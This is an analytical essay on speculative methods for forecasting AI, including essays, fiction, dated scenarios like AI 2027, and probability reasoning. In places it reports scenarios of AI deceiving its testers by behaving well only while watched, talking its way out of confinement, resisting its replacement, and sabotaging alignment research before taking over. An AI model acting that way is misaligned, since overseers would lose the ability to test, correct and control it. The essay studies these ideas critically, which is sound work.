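# Speculative Methods for Thinking About AI's Future: Essays, Alternative History, Science Fiction and Macrohistory

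## What are these methods, and what can each be evidence for?

Speculative methods are ways of thinking about the future that go beyond what present data can settle. *Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025), a mostly hostile overview of the field, describes speculation as imagination combined with extrapolation from existing knowledge. People speculated about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning machines that do work which otherwise takes a human or animal mind, long before anyone could build such a machine, and they still do. We have no direct precedent for judging whether machines will come to outthink people, or what would follow if they did.

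Four such methods recur in writing about AI. The first is the speculative essay: non-fiction whose author argues from stated assumptions to a picture of the future. The wartime code-breaker Jack Good wrote a famous one in the 1960s, reasoning that a machine able to design better machines would set off a runaway growth in ability. Many essays contain a scenario, which is a described sequence of future events, and a careful author says whether the sequence is meant as possible, likely or desirable. (AI 2027, a dated account of the next few years that appeared in 2025, is a scenario at full length.)

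Alternative history starts with a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past fact had been different, and works out the events that follow. For example, a writer might ask whether the Victorians would have had a science of AI if Charles Babbage had finished his mechanical computer in the 1840s.

Science fiction analysis is the systematic study of what fictional works assume, omit or spread about a technology. Ed Finn, who founded Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, reports one such study in the *Issues in Science and Technology* essay *Step Into the Free and Infinite Laboratory of the Mind*. He and his colleagues classified the AI systems in recent fiction and found them ambiguous on basic points such as who owned or controlled them.

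Macrohistory is the search for patterns, stages or growth laws over centuries or millennia. For example, an economist might fit a curve to ten thousand years of world output and ask whether AI will make it steeper.

Surveys, trend extrapolation and prediction markets are narrower methods, which usually produce a figure or a date that can later be checked. A survey collects what people already believe. Trend extrapolation extends a measured series, such as the computing power used to train AI systems, into the future. In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay, for example, one dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents can be read as a probability of 30 percent. Essays and alternative histories give an account of how one thing leads to another, and may never attach a number to it. The two groups overlap, since macrohistory with a fitted curve is trend extrapolation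 on a very long series, and scenario writers often use trend lines.

### What a speculative work can support

It is tempting to ask of an essay or a story simply whether it is right. That question runs together several claims which need quite different support:

1. An outcome is possible, and the description of it hangs together.
2. A given mechanism could produce it.
3. It has a given probability.
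4. People believe in it, hope for it or fear it.

In a familiar kind of short story, a company trains an AI system and tests it for obedience. The system works out when it is being tested, behaves well until the test ends, and pursues other goals once the company connects it to the outside world.

The story is decent evidence for the first claim, because it gives a coherent counterexample to the assumption that a system which passes every test must be safe. But it is easy to make a story coherent, even one about time travel, and coherence is far from enough to show that engineers could build such a system.

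The second depends on how the author tells the story. If the author writes only that the machine "woke up", the reader has no mechanism to assess. Suppose instead the author shows that the system could tell a test from ordinary use, that it had a goal which training had not removed, and that good behaviour under test protected that goal. The reader then has three conditions to check in real systems. The reader can't check them within the story, because the author decides what works there.

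On the third claim the story is worth almost nothing, and a little arithmetic shows why. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be written as

odds after reading = odds before reading × P(story exists, if such deception is common) ÷ P(story exists, if such deception is rare).

A novelist can write this story equally well in either world, so the ratio of the two probabilities is close to one and the odds barely change. But if the author is an engineer fictionalising a real laboratory incident, the incident is the evidence and the story is only a report of it.

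The same text can again be strong evidence for the fourth claim, at least when there are many others like it. One story shows only that one person thought of the idea, while two hundred stories with large sales show that the idea holds many people's attention, although people also buy stories because they are entertaining.

Nobody in this debate defends fiction as forecasting. Finn calls its role exploratory and admits to "a zillion misses" for every hit, and Grba says it can offer metaphors and thought experiments but not valid foresight. They disagree about whether and how fiction can give readers new ideas. Finn argues that a reader who has absorbed a story's causal rules can work out consequences the author never wrote down. Grba replies that fiction made for popular consumption mostly reflects habits of mind its audience already has, which makes it a poor way of discovering new ones.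 Finn's best example is the legal scholar Ryan Calo, who wrote that a story by Paolo Bacigalupi had shown him a connection in robotics law that had never occurred to him. This is a single case, and it comes from the project that commissioned the story. But it is the right sort of case, because Calo could test the connection against the law without trusting the plot.

### Some terms from probability

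Claims of the third kind need a reference class and a base rate. A reference class is the set of past cases with which someone compares a new case, and a base rate is how often an outcome occurred within that class. If 12 of 40 earlier technologies reached most households within twenty years of their invention (the figures are made up), the base rate is 30 percent, which is a sensible starting point for the forty-first. Choosing the class is difficult because advanced AI could belong with software products, with general-purpose technologies like electricity, or with the arrival of a more capable species in a habitat. Each class gives a different base rate, and the last has few recorded cases.

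The conjunction rule holds that a combination of events can never be more probable than any one of them. For two events,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A) ≤ P(A).

A long scenario can be improbable even when each step is likely. If a scenario has five steps, each 80 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. With ten steps, it falls to about 11 percent. This is evidence against that particular sequence of steps. Critics of detailed scenarios sometimes forget that it is much weaker evidence against the final outcome, since other sequences could lead to it.

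Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70 percent probability, about 70 in every hundred happen. Calibration can therefore be judged only over many forecasts. If an essayist gives one outcome a probability of 90 percent, a single result can't confirm or refute that estimate. Good calibration also isn't enough to make a forecast useful. Someone who always repeats the base rate may be well calibrated but add nothing about the particular case.

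### From Butler to the think tanks

These distinctions help in reading *Darwin Among the Machines*, the earliest well-known essay on machines as humanity's successors. *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed it on 13 June 1863 as a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler. According to the book chapter *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after reaching the colony and had already published a dialogue about it in the same paper.

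Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argues that they all descend from the lever, as animals descend from simple ancestors, and that their usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection. The watch, for example, is a smaller descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Because machines improve far faster than animals do, and people keep making them better at regulating themselves, Butler concludes that people are building their own successors. He expects machines to treat humans about as well as humans treat horses and dogs, because machines will need people to feed them, repair them and help them breed. He then calls for the destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, human servitude to machines has already begun.

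Butler's picture is coherent, and selection by usefulness is a real process. He also saw the gap in his own case: machines could not reproduce without people. But the analogy doesn't show that such a process must end in machine supremacy. People have bred dogs for usefulness for thousands of years and still control them. Butler supports the probability of this outcome only with his assurance that it is "simply a question of time". He later moved the idea into fiction, in the "Book of the Machines" in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

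In February 1923, sixty years after the letter, the Cambridge scientist J. B. S. Haldane asked a university debating society whether Butler's vision, "in which man becomes a mere parasite of machinery", was correct. The talk came out as a small book that year; the American edition is Haldane (1924), *Daedalus; or, Science and the Future*. Most of it concerns biology. Its boldest passage is an imagined essay by "a rather stupid undergraduate" 150 years in the future, who mentions in passing that the first child gestated outside a womb was born in 1951. Haldane thought exact prophecy almost hopeless, and claimed only that recent scientific work already foreshadowed every practical advance he described.

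Haldane's passage on energy supports its proposed mechanism better than its date. He expected England to run on rows of metal windmills. On windy days, surplus current would split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which engineers would liquefy, store in huge insulated tanks and recombine when the wind dropped. Readers can check this mechanism. He says a tank 100 yards square and 60 feet deep would lose proportionally less than a thousandth as much to evaporation as a two-foot tank. Comparing surface with volume alone gives about one sixty-fourth, so he either assumed far better insulation on the large tank or made a mistake. His argument still holds, because large tanks do lose proportionally less. He gives no comparable reasoning for his date, four hundred years ahead.

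*Daedalus* sold so well that its publisher built a series on it, To-Day and To-Morrow, which ran to 110 short volumes by 1931. Saunders (2018), in *Post-War Imagination and the Narrative of (Future) History*, calls the series' main mode "speculative non-fiction", in which a writer described the present state of a subject and then projected it, usually fifty to a hundred years ahead. He uses "future history" for the device of Haldane's undergraduate, in which a later historian looks back on events that have not happened yet. This device makes strange inventions feel familiar, which helps readers take a possibility seriously but doesn't make it more likely.

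The series took up thinking machines in 1928 with H. Stafford Hatfield's *Automaton*. Hatfield raised the possibility of a "mechanical brain", according to the chapter abstract *The machine man of 1925*. But he wrongly judged the difficulty of getting a machine to read print and handwriting "insuperable", in a passage reproduced in Alembic Rare Books' *The Difficulty Would be Stupendous*.

After the Second World War, research institutes took up much of this work and tried to make it systematic. The best-known product is the Delphi method from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Experts give their estimates without knowing who else is on the panel. The researchers then summarise the reasons behind the extreme answers and send them to the whole group to consider further. RAND's later critique dates the method to the late 1940s, while the Institute for the Future's *Our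 Future History* dates it to the late 1950s and credits Olaf Helmer, who wanted to replace the "haphazard intuitive gambles" of isolated futurists. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) brought the method to a wide readership through its forecasts of scientific and technological breakthroughs.

Oxford University Press's *To-Day and To-Morrow* (2019), a post on the old series, grants that data-driven methods have greatly improved short-range prediction, from weather to epidemics. But it argues that data are always about the past and that groups smooth away odd ideas, whereas one writer with a hundred pages can follow an odd idea to its end. This argument supports using essays for claims about possibility and mechanism, but it gives no reason to trust the essayist's probabilities over the panel's.

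### Avin's map

The fullest chart of the options for AI is Avin (2024), *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey that runs from novels to role-playing games. Shahar Avin warns that his examples lean towards the regions, languages and disciplines he knows best. Condensed, his comparison looks like this:

| Tool | What it offers | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional narratives | Free imagination, fairly open to anyone | Weak realism, little accountability |
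| Books from a single discipline | Depth of fact and argument | Poor prediction; expert disagreement can paralyse readers |
| Surveys | A snapshot of current beliefs | Poor prediction; frequent misunderstanding |
| Interdisciplinary studies | A view of the whole problem | Groupthink; hard to scope |
| Evidence synthesis | A broad evidence base, prepared for policy | Slow; the evidence may be partial |
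| Extrapolating data trends | Measurements that few people contest | Feedback and sudden breaks in the trend |
| Workshops, role-play, interactive fiction | Participants explore choices themselves | Costly, or limited by the designers' skill |

Avin's map has no row for alternative history, macrohistory or prediction markets, but his general conclusion, that no existing tool reliably predicts the future of AI, still applies to them. He thinks the tools can widen the range of futures that people consider, which leaves them less open to surprise, and give them a shared vocabulary for arguing about which futures to seek or avoid. He would use even expert surveys as data about current belief rather than as calibrated forecasts, because they record what experts think but not why, and the whole group may be wrong in the same direction.

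Avin can point to a poor record of expert prediction about AI to support the negative half of that verdict. He also argues for the positive half, which is plausible, but the survey doesn't measure whether a scenario changes what readers think is possible. He describes one way it could fail, which the biologist Drew Endy calls a "half pipe of doom". All the attention runs to the utopian or catastrophic extreme, and very little stays in between. A reader could know fifty stories, all of them extreme, and still have considered only a narrow range of futures. Avin proposes judging all the stories and forecasts together, asking which ones dominate without good reason and which tools people neglect. He thought realistic role-play informed by data was neglected, and that judgement led to a working game, *Intelligence Rising*.

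## How does an essay reason from an assumption to a future?

Avin found experts' books about the future strong on argument but poor at prediction, partly because of how experts usually build such arguments. They assume something about the future, hold the rest of present knowledge constant, work out what follows, and name what could block it. Suppose lorries can drive themselves cheaply. If people still buy about as many goods and lorries still need roads, hauliers will switch to moving freight at night, when the roads are empty, and motorway cafés will lose much of their trade. A law requiring a human in every cab would block most of this.

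The author has to hold something constant, because nothing would follow from the premise if everything else could change along with it. Essays often go wrong by holding constant something that the premise would change. Cheap freight, for example, might lead people to order far more goods, which would fill the roads at night as well. Avin lists such hidden feedback among the reasons expert predictions do badly, along with bias, partial perspectives and trends that change or stop.

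### Good's intelligence explosion

The best-known argument of this kind about AI takes up a single paragraph. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Laid out in steps, his reasoning runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. Good thought it more probable than not that this would happen within the twentieth century.
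2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI improving AI, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
5. The first such machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

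The second step is hard to dispute, and the third more or less follows from the definition, since people designed the first machine and it is a better designer than they are. The fourth does not follow from the earlier steps, because each machine can be better than the last without any explosion. If the first machine scores 100, its first redesign adds 20 points, and each later redesign adds half as much as the one before, the scores are 120, 130, 135 and so on, never reaching 140. If the gains shrink more slowly, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first one, there is no ceiling, but a million redesigns still add only about 288 points. If every redesign instead adds 20 percent, the score passes 600 after ten redesigns. Even then, growth is rapid only if each redesign is quick, and a redesign could be slow if the new machine needs a new chip factory.

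So the argument has a hidden premise that the returns to added intelligence do not shrink too fast. Good had come much closer to stating this premise three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He supposed that engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby would then cost many times more, but a further "small percentage increase in cost" would be enough for a baby Newton or better. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

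The part about Newton is plausible, since his brain was presumably built on much the same plan as everyone else's. But it is little evidence about intelligence beyond Newton's, where the explosion has to happen. Good saw that intelligence might have a ceiling, because a brain above a certain size might run into problems of organisation that it couldn't overcome, as firms and countries can. This would explain why people are not much cleverer than they are. He preferred other explanations, such as the weight of head that a human body can carry, and called it "odds on" that no ceiling existed. He also noticed that a selfish machine might object to designing its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead.

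In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, recast Good's claim as a question about cognitive reinvestment, in which a mind uses its intelligence to become more intelligent, much as a firm reinvests profits to grow. He describes the rate of return as an open problem. Grba complains that writers on superintelligence often just assume uninhibited self-improvement. This criticism is fair to the 1965 paragraph but less so to the 1962 essay.

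By the conjunction rule, an essay is only as strong as its weakest premise. Much of an essay's value lies in making that premise visible, so that readers can look for evidence about it. The 1962 essay does this better than the other, although Good's guess in it that all this would happen by 1978 was badly wrong.

### Vinge's singularity

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, gave the argument its most influential later form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He listed four ways it might arrive: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

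Listing alternatives protects an argument against the conjunction rule, because only one of them has to succeed. If four routes each had an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 76 percent. But Vinge says that the first three of his routes depend in large part on progress in computer hardware. Those three could easily fail together, so the chance that at least one route succeeds is lower than if all four were independent.

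Vinge's more original claim is that our existing models could not predict a future with minds much faster than ours. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such experiments faster still would open a comparable gap between themselves and us. Vinge called the point where our models would stop working the Singularity, and he reported that science fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

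Taken strictly, this would rule out any essay about what comes afterwards, including the later pages of Vinge's own, where he infers that the new minds would share thoughts far faster than speech allows and could copy and merge parts of themselves. We can probably predict more than he suggests, just as a club chess player who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict quite confidently that the grandmaster will win.

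Vinge also argued that the obvious ways to avoid this future would fail. He thought every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. That argument holds when rivals can break a ban in secret, but it is weaker when they can inspect one another. He thought confining the machine would fail too. If it thought a million times faster than its guards, each of their days would give it about 2,700 years to come up with helpful advice that would also lead to its release. The unstated premise is that the guards would read the advice and act on it.

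He thought that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of the idea, since such a machine would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. This is a little unfair, because Good (1959) had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of humanity, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

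Vinge described more clearly than most writers on this subject what we should expect to see if he was wrong. Hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever wake up.

### Hanson's copied workers

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, got round Vinge's wall in *The Age of Em* (2016) by choosing a technology whose minds would be human. Engineers scan a particular person's brain in fine detail, model how each kind of cell processes signals, and run the whole model on a computer, where it thinks and talks as the original person would. Hanson calls the result an em, short for emulation. The book applies standard economics and other social science to a world full of ems, covering topics from the cooling of their cities to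 their love affairs. It is the most explicit example of the method, because nearly all its conclusions depend on one assumption, which Hanson states at the start.

Some made-up figures illustrate Robin Hanson's derivation of wages for ems, or brain emulations. An em engineer earns $40 an hour and costs $2 an hour to run, counting hardware, energy and cooling. Copying her takes very little time, and the copy already has her training, so anyone who pays for another copy gains $38 for every hour it works. Firms therefore make more copies, and each one adds to the supply of engineers and lowers the wage slightly. Copying is still profitable when the wage is $20 or even $5, and stops only when the wage is close to $2, which is subsistence for an em.

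If firms can build computers quickly, stronger demand for engineers doesn't raise wages, because firms make more copies instead of paying more. Human wages in rich countries have stayed above subsistence partly because a new worker takes about twenty years to grow up. In Hanson's world, ordinary people can't live on what an em earns, so they live on what they own, and those who own nothing are in trouble. He is more optimistic about the ems, who need not go hungry on subsistence wages and could have luxurious virtual homes for almost nothing.

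This might not happen if most people refuse to be copied on such terms. Hanson answers that a few willing people are enough, since copies of each can fill any number of jobs. Governments might also limit copying, but he expects places that allow it to outgrow those that don't. This second answer is much weaker, because it fails if the main powers agree on a limit and can enforce it.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book in 2016, thought Hanson had stopped his reasoning too early. He argued that competition fierce enough to drive wages to subsistence should also drive firms to edit the ems, removing whatever doesn't help them work, until they are no longer much like people. Hanson's defence is that the brain is very hard to redesign, so early ems would allow only small adjustments, and that he is describing an early period that might last only a year or two of calendar time.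 This defence is consistent, but it limits his forecast to that period.

Other critics doubted that emulation would come before other kinds of human-level AI. Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their specialities had come in twenty years, and they typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way to human ability. At that pace the rest would take two to four centuries, long enough for brain emulation to arrive first. In 2026 the premise that emulation comes first looks like the book's weakest, since trained neural networks write software and hold long conversations, and nobody has emulated a human brain.

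The wage argument holds up surprisingly well despite the failure, because it depends on workers that firms can copy cheaply and a supply of computers that keeps up with demand, not on brain scans. The chapters on em friendship and ageing lose most of their force because they depend on ems having human minds. Readers can separate the book's conclusions this way only because Hanson was so clear about what each one was based on.

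### Amodei's limits on speed

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, starts from a different premise. He assumes an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks on anything a person could do through a computer, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sets aside when it will arrive and asks what happens in the five to ten years afterwards.

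His main tool is the economist's idea of marginal returns. An air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, and in the same way extra intelligence may gain little when something else is scarce. Amodei names five such things:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- data, which particle physicists lack however clever they are
- intrinsic complexity, which makes chaotic systems unpredictable
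- constraints from humans, such as laws and habits
- physical laws

This separates two questions that Good had run together. One is whether intelligence helps much in making more intelligence, and the other is whether it helps much with everything else. In a footnote Amodei accepts that AI will probably build better AI, but expects the effect to be smaller than people imagine, because other shortages will take over. (An editor of the 1962 volume made a similar point in a note to Good's essay, with psychical research as the example of a problem too hard for any machine to hurry.)

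Amodei develops his argument most fully for biology. Biology has about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than on luck. Many could have come sooner. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Many such discoveries also don't depend on one another, so teams could pursue them at the same time. Amodei concludes that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as frequent, which would bring 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years.

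Amodei's figure is ten times rather than a hundred because experiments take time and some must wait for the results of others. If waiting makes up a fifth of a project, even infinitely fast thinking can make the project only five times faster. A tenfold gain on a single project would require waiting to take up no more than a tenth of it, which seems optimistic for work that involves animals or patients. So Amodei's figure relies on running many projects at once. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though the yearly rate is at least as high in the first case, because a single year leaves too little time for the unavoidable delays.

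The premise that needs most support is that someone clever enough could still make hundreds of discoveries like CRISPR. Amodei relies on his general experience as a biologist and argues from discoveries that succeeded, but we can't infer from the delay before each one how many similar discoveries remain. A reader in a LessWrong discussion of *Machines of Loving Grace* challenged the figure from the opposite direction, doubting that anyone could confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of the limits.

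In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a much darker essay with nearly the same premise. Quartz counted twelve uses of his phrase for that premise, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he had asked what would follow if everything went right, which removed the risks by assumption. In the new essay he dropped that assumption, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* he described AI seizing power, autocrats using it for repression, and individuals making biological weapons. He claimed only that such disasters were plausible.

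He also accused pessimists of relying on a hidden assumption about how AI systems would pursue goals. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a reply on LessWrong, counters that the pessimists had argued for this point rather than assumed it. Readers can check who is right by looking for the argument, so this dispute is more productive than most about AI's future.

In 2024 Amodei allowed about a year from start to finish for a drug that works really well, citing the nine-month approval of the COVID vaccines. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline, and that without reform AI will "simply jam or overload this system". A wait that long would use up most of the five-to-ten-year window in his biology forecast. He still expects very effective drugs to move faster, and he wants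 regulators to decide now what evidence from AI simulations they would accept in place of some animal tests. But the compressed century now plainly depends on governments changing their rules, which was only one item on a list in 2024.

He also no longer sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive. He writes that it is likely if AI's scaling laws hold for another year or two. The best-known scaling laws relate computing power to how well a model predicts text. His argument also assumes that better prediction will keep leading to better science, which has held up well so far but isn't part of those laws.

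Amodei has a large financial interest in all this, and he knows how it looks. In 2024 he wrote that it was bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", finance slang for promoting what you own. A warning that AI will soon be immensely powerful also promotes AI. Quartz said that the January essay reads partly as a positioning statement, and Anthropic released a legislative proposal alongside the June essay. The proposal would let government block the release of dangerous models, including Anthropic's. That would be a real burden on the company, though large firms can bear it more easily than small ones.

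This matters for which premises Amodei chooses and for those that outsiders can't check, but it doesn't affect whether his conclusions follow from his premises. Anyone can look up how long drug approvals take, but when he writes that AI models now produce most of the code at major AI companies, readers mostly have to take the companies' word for it.

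## How is a dated scenario of AI's future built?

Amodei describes what powerful AI might achieve within a decade, but he doesn't say which company builds it first, how its rivals respond, or in what month any of it happens. The writer of a dated scenario has to decide all of these things, which creates many more ways to be wrong. The writer also has to settle questions an essayist rarely faces, such as how many surprises a realistic future should contain.

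*AI 2027* is a good case to study because its authors have been very open about how they made it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs a small group called the AI Futures Project, published it in April 2025 with colleagues including Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen. *AI 2027* argues that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. In an August 2026 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland described in detail how they built the scenario. He said that plenty of people talked about AI takeover but hardly anyone had worked through what one would look like.

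The story starts in mid-2025. Until the end of 2026, it is mostly about AI systems getting better at writing code, which speeds up AI research. Early in 2027, when a fictional American company called OpenBrain has nearly automated coding, China steals the weights of its model (the numbers that make up a trained AI system). Over the rest of the year, OpenBrain's AI systems keep improving AI until the company has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The systems also become misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and they seem to be sabotaging the research that might correct this. An employee quits and leaks the warning signs to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and company leaders then votes on whether to slow down, with China only a few months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, its AI systems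 build successors that share their goals, robots build more robots, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the other, the company slows down a little and switches to a safer design, which works.

### Who did what, and in what order

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo, and Thomas Larsen joined them around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, but all three worked on nearly every part of the story. Romeo Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security. Near the end, Larsen did much of the drafting while Lifland worked on the forecasts of timelines (when AI would automate coding) and takeoff (how fast AI would improve after that). Scott Alexander, the blogger who had reviewed Hanson's book, spent much less time than the others. But he rewrote several drafts,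 including the last, to make them more engaging, and Lifland thinks this probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

The authors published their forecasts alongside the story, but did only some of the forecasting before writing it. Dean finished much of the compute forecast early, and his figures went into the story largely unchanged. When they came to the AI's goals, the authors realised they didn't know what to write, so they listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later, when moving the story to 2028 or halving the speed of takeoff would have meant a lot of rewriting. These forecasts somewhat influenced the spacing of the milestones, but mainly explained what the authors already thought.

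The year came from Kokotajlo's judgement in 2024. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require them to notice their own mistakes and change approach. He also thought companies had hardly begun to train them for this. On every benchmark he could find, AI systems would reach the maximum score no later than 2027 if the trend continued.

The takeoff forecast estimated how long people would need for each step without AI help, then divided that time by how much faster AI would make them. In an example that Lifland gave from memory, people working alone would take three years to get from an AI system that beats the best programmers to one that also beats the best researchers. If the first system makes research five times faster, this step takes about seven months. The speed-ups were based partly on survey questions, such as how much slower research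 would go with a tenth of the computing power for experiments. Lifland considers the estimate of how long people would need alone the weakest part of the method because it is hard even to know how to ask about it.

Forecasters normally describe one outcome, and the authors thought the race ending was more likely. They added the other ending partly to show which decisions would separate success from failure, and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look more certain than they were. They had also tried to write a better ending, in which the world slowed down for much longer than two or three months, but they couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that made it seem realistic. The published happy ending therefore depends on luck, because nobody in it has time to make sure the safer design works. The failed draft is only weak evidence that a long slowdown would be hard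 to arrange, because the failure also depended on how well the authors could imagine one, and in 2026 the same group published a scenario with a ten-year delay.

### Choosing the year, the details and the surprises

Lifland says the aim was to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. But a plausible date could be either the most likely year or the median, the date the event is as likely to come before as after. Suppose a forecaster gives superhuman AI a 5 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 18 percent in 2027, 14 in 2028, 10 in 2029 and 8 in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median falls in 2030.

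When the authors began writing AI 2027, 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median. By the time they published, his median was 2028, as he later wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, and Lifland's was around 2031. They kept 2027 because the whole team still saw it as one of the most likely years, and because changing it was so much work. Readers who took the title for the date the authors expected were off by one to four years. One such reader told Kokotajlo that, for better or worse, the number had become his claim to fame.

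Each added detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole, because of the conjunction rule. In AI 2027, the AI systems come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as resources, for their own sake. Lifland remembers giving this a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent, and any other specific goal would have been unlikely too. Because the story contains several such guesses, it makes little sense to ask whether all of it will come true. A fairer test is whether it is right about the timing, the misalignment and the government's involvement, the few large points on which the authors say they tried to pick the most likely option.

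The story simplifies the American side to one leading company. This makes it easier to follow, but Lifland accepts that a close race between several companies would probably shorten the months-long gap between what OpenBrain has and what the public can see, and could increase the pressure to cut corners.

Surprises are harder to handle. Suppose some startling event has a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. In every month the likeliest thing is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who always chooses the likeliest thing will never include it. But if the months are independent, the chance of at least one such event over 24 months is

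1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 0.52,

or about 52 percent. With five different kinds of startling event, each equally likely and independent of the others, the chance of getting through two years without any is below 3 percent, and on average there would be three or four.

The uneventful story can still be the most likely one. With only one kind of event, it has a 48 percent chance of being right, while a story with exactly one such event, in the ninth month, has about a 1.5 percent chance. The most probable sequence of events is therefore often untypical, because it is much calmer than most of the alternatives. A writer could address this by listing possible surprises with their monthly chances, rolling dice to see which ones happen, and including those in the story. Lifland thinks that he and his colleagues probably should have sampled more of these events. But each one is improbable, so critics can easily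 single it out and ridicule it.

### The dispute over the timelines model

The most technical criticism of AI 2027 was about its timelines model. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task that AI systems can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time the task takes a skilled person. The authors extended METR's trend until it was long enough for a "superhuman coder", which can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. (They also had a more complicated model, but most of the argument was about this one.)

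They gave a 45 percent weight to steady exponential growth, in which task length keeps doubling at the same pace. Another 45 percent went to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the rest went to something slower. This shortening has a dramatic effect. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that 4.05, and all the doublings there could ever be take

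5 + 4.5 + 4.05 + … = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months.

On this curve, AI systems become able to handle tasks of any length after just over four years, whether they start from tasks of one hour or one second. If each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the one before, instead of 10 percent, reaching that point takes just over eight years. Lifland says he and his colleagues chose 10 percent because it seemed roughly reasonable, and that their original model included no uncertainty about it.

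In June 2025 a physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique, with this curve as one of its main targets. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* defends superexponential growth with two arguments. The first is that an AI system better than people at everything would succeed at tasks of every length, so the trend must eventually reach infinity, which steady doubling can't do. The second is that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes many new skills, but going from thousand-year to two-thousand-year tasks takes few.

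Both arguments are reasonable, but they support only the claim that growth speeds up at some point. They provide very little evidence about when, and the forecast date depends on that timing. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Lifland, asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data just as well and get 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland said this problem is currently unavoidable in forecasts of this kind. The AI Futures Project also agreed with titotal that many different curves fit the same data.

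Other readers of the critique were divided. *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* welcomed its substance but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data. In *The Practical Value of Flawed Models*, a writer who had tried the code reported setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero because it looked suspicious.

The critique also turned up plain mistakes, including one in the code that estimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Correcting it made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. After the authors had addressed all the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and a few they had found themselves, the median under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. This almost doubled the time from publication to the median date, from 28 months to 55. The probability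 of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30. The AI Futures Project, which paid each critic $500, calls revisions of this size normal in a young field, and it may be right.

Lifland has since explained a deeper error in the same part of the model. The authors assumed that if AI makes a software team work twice as fast, software progress will also be twice as fast. But the team uses up the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work, and progress doesn't keep pace with effort.

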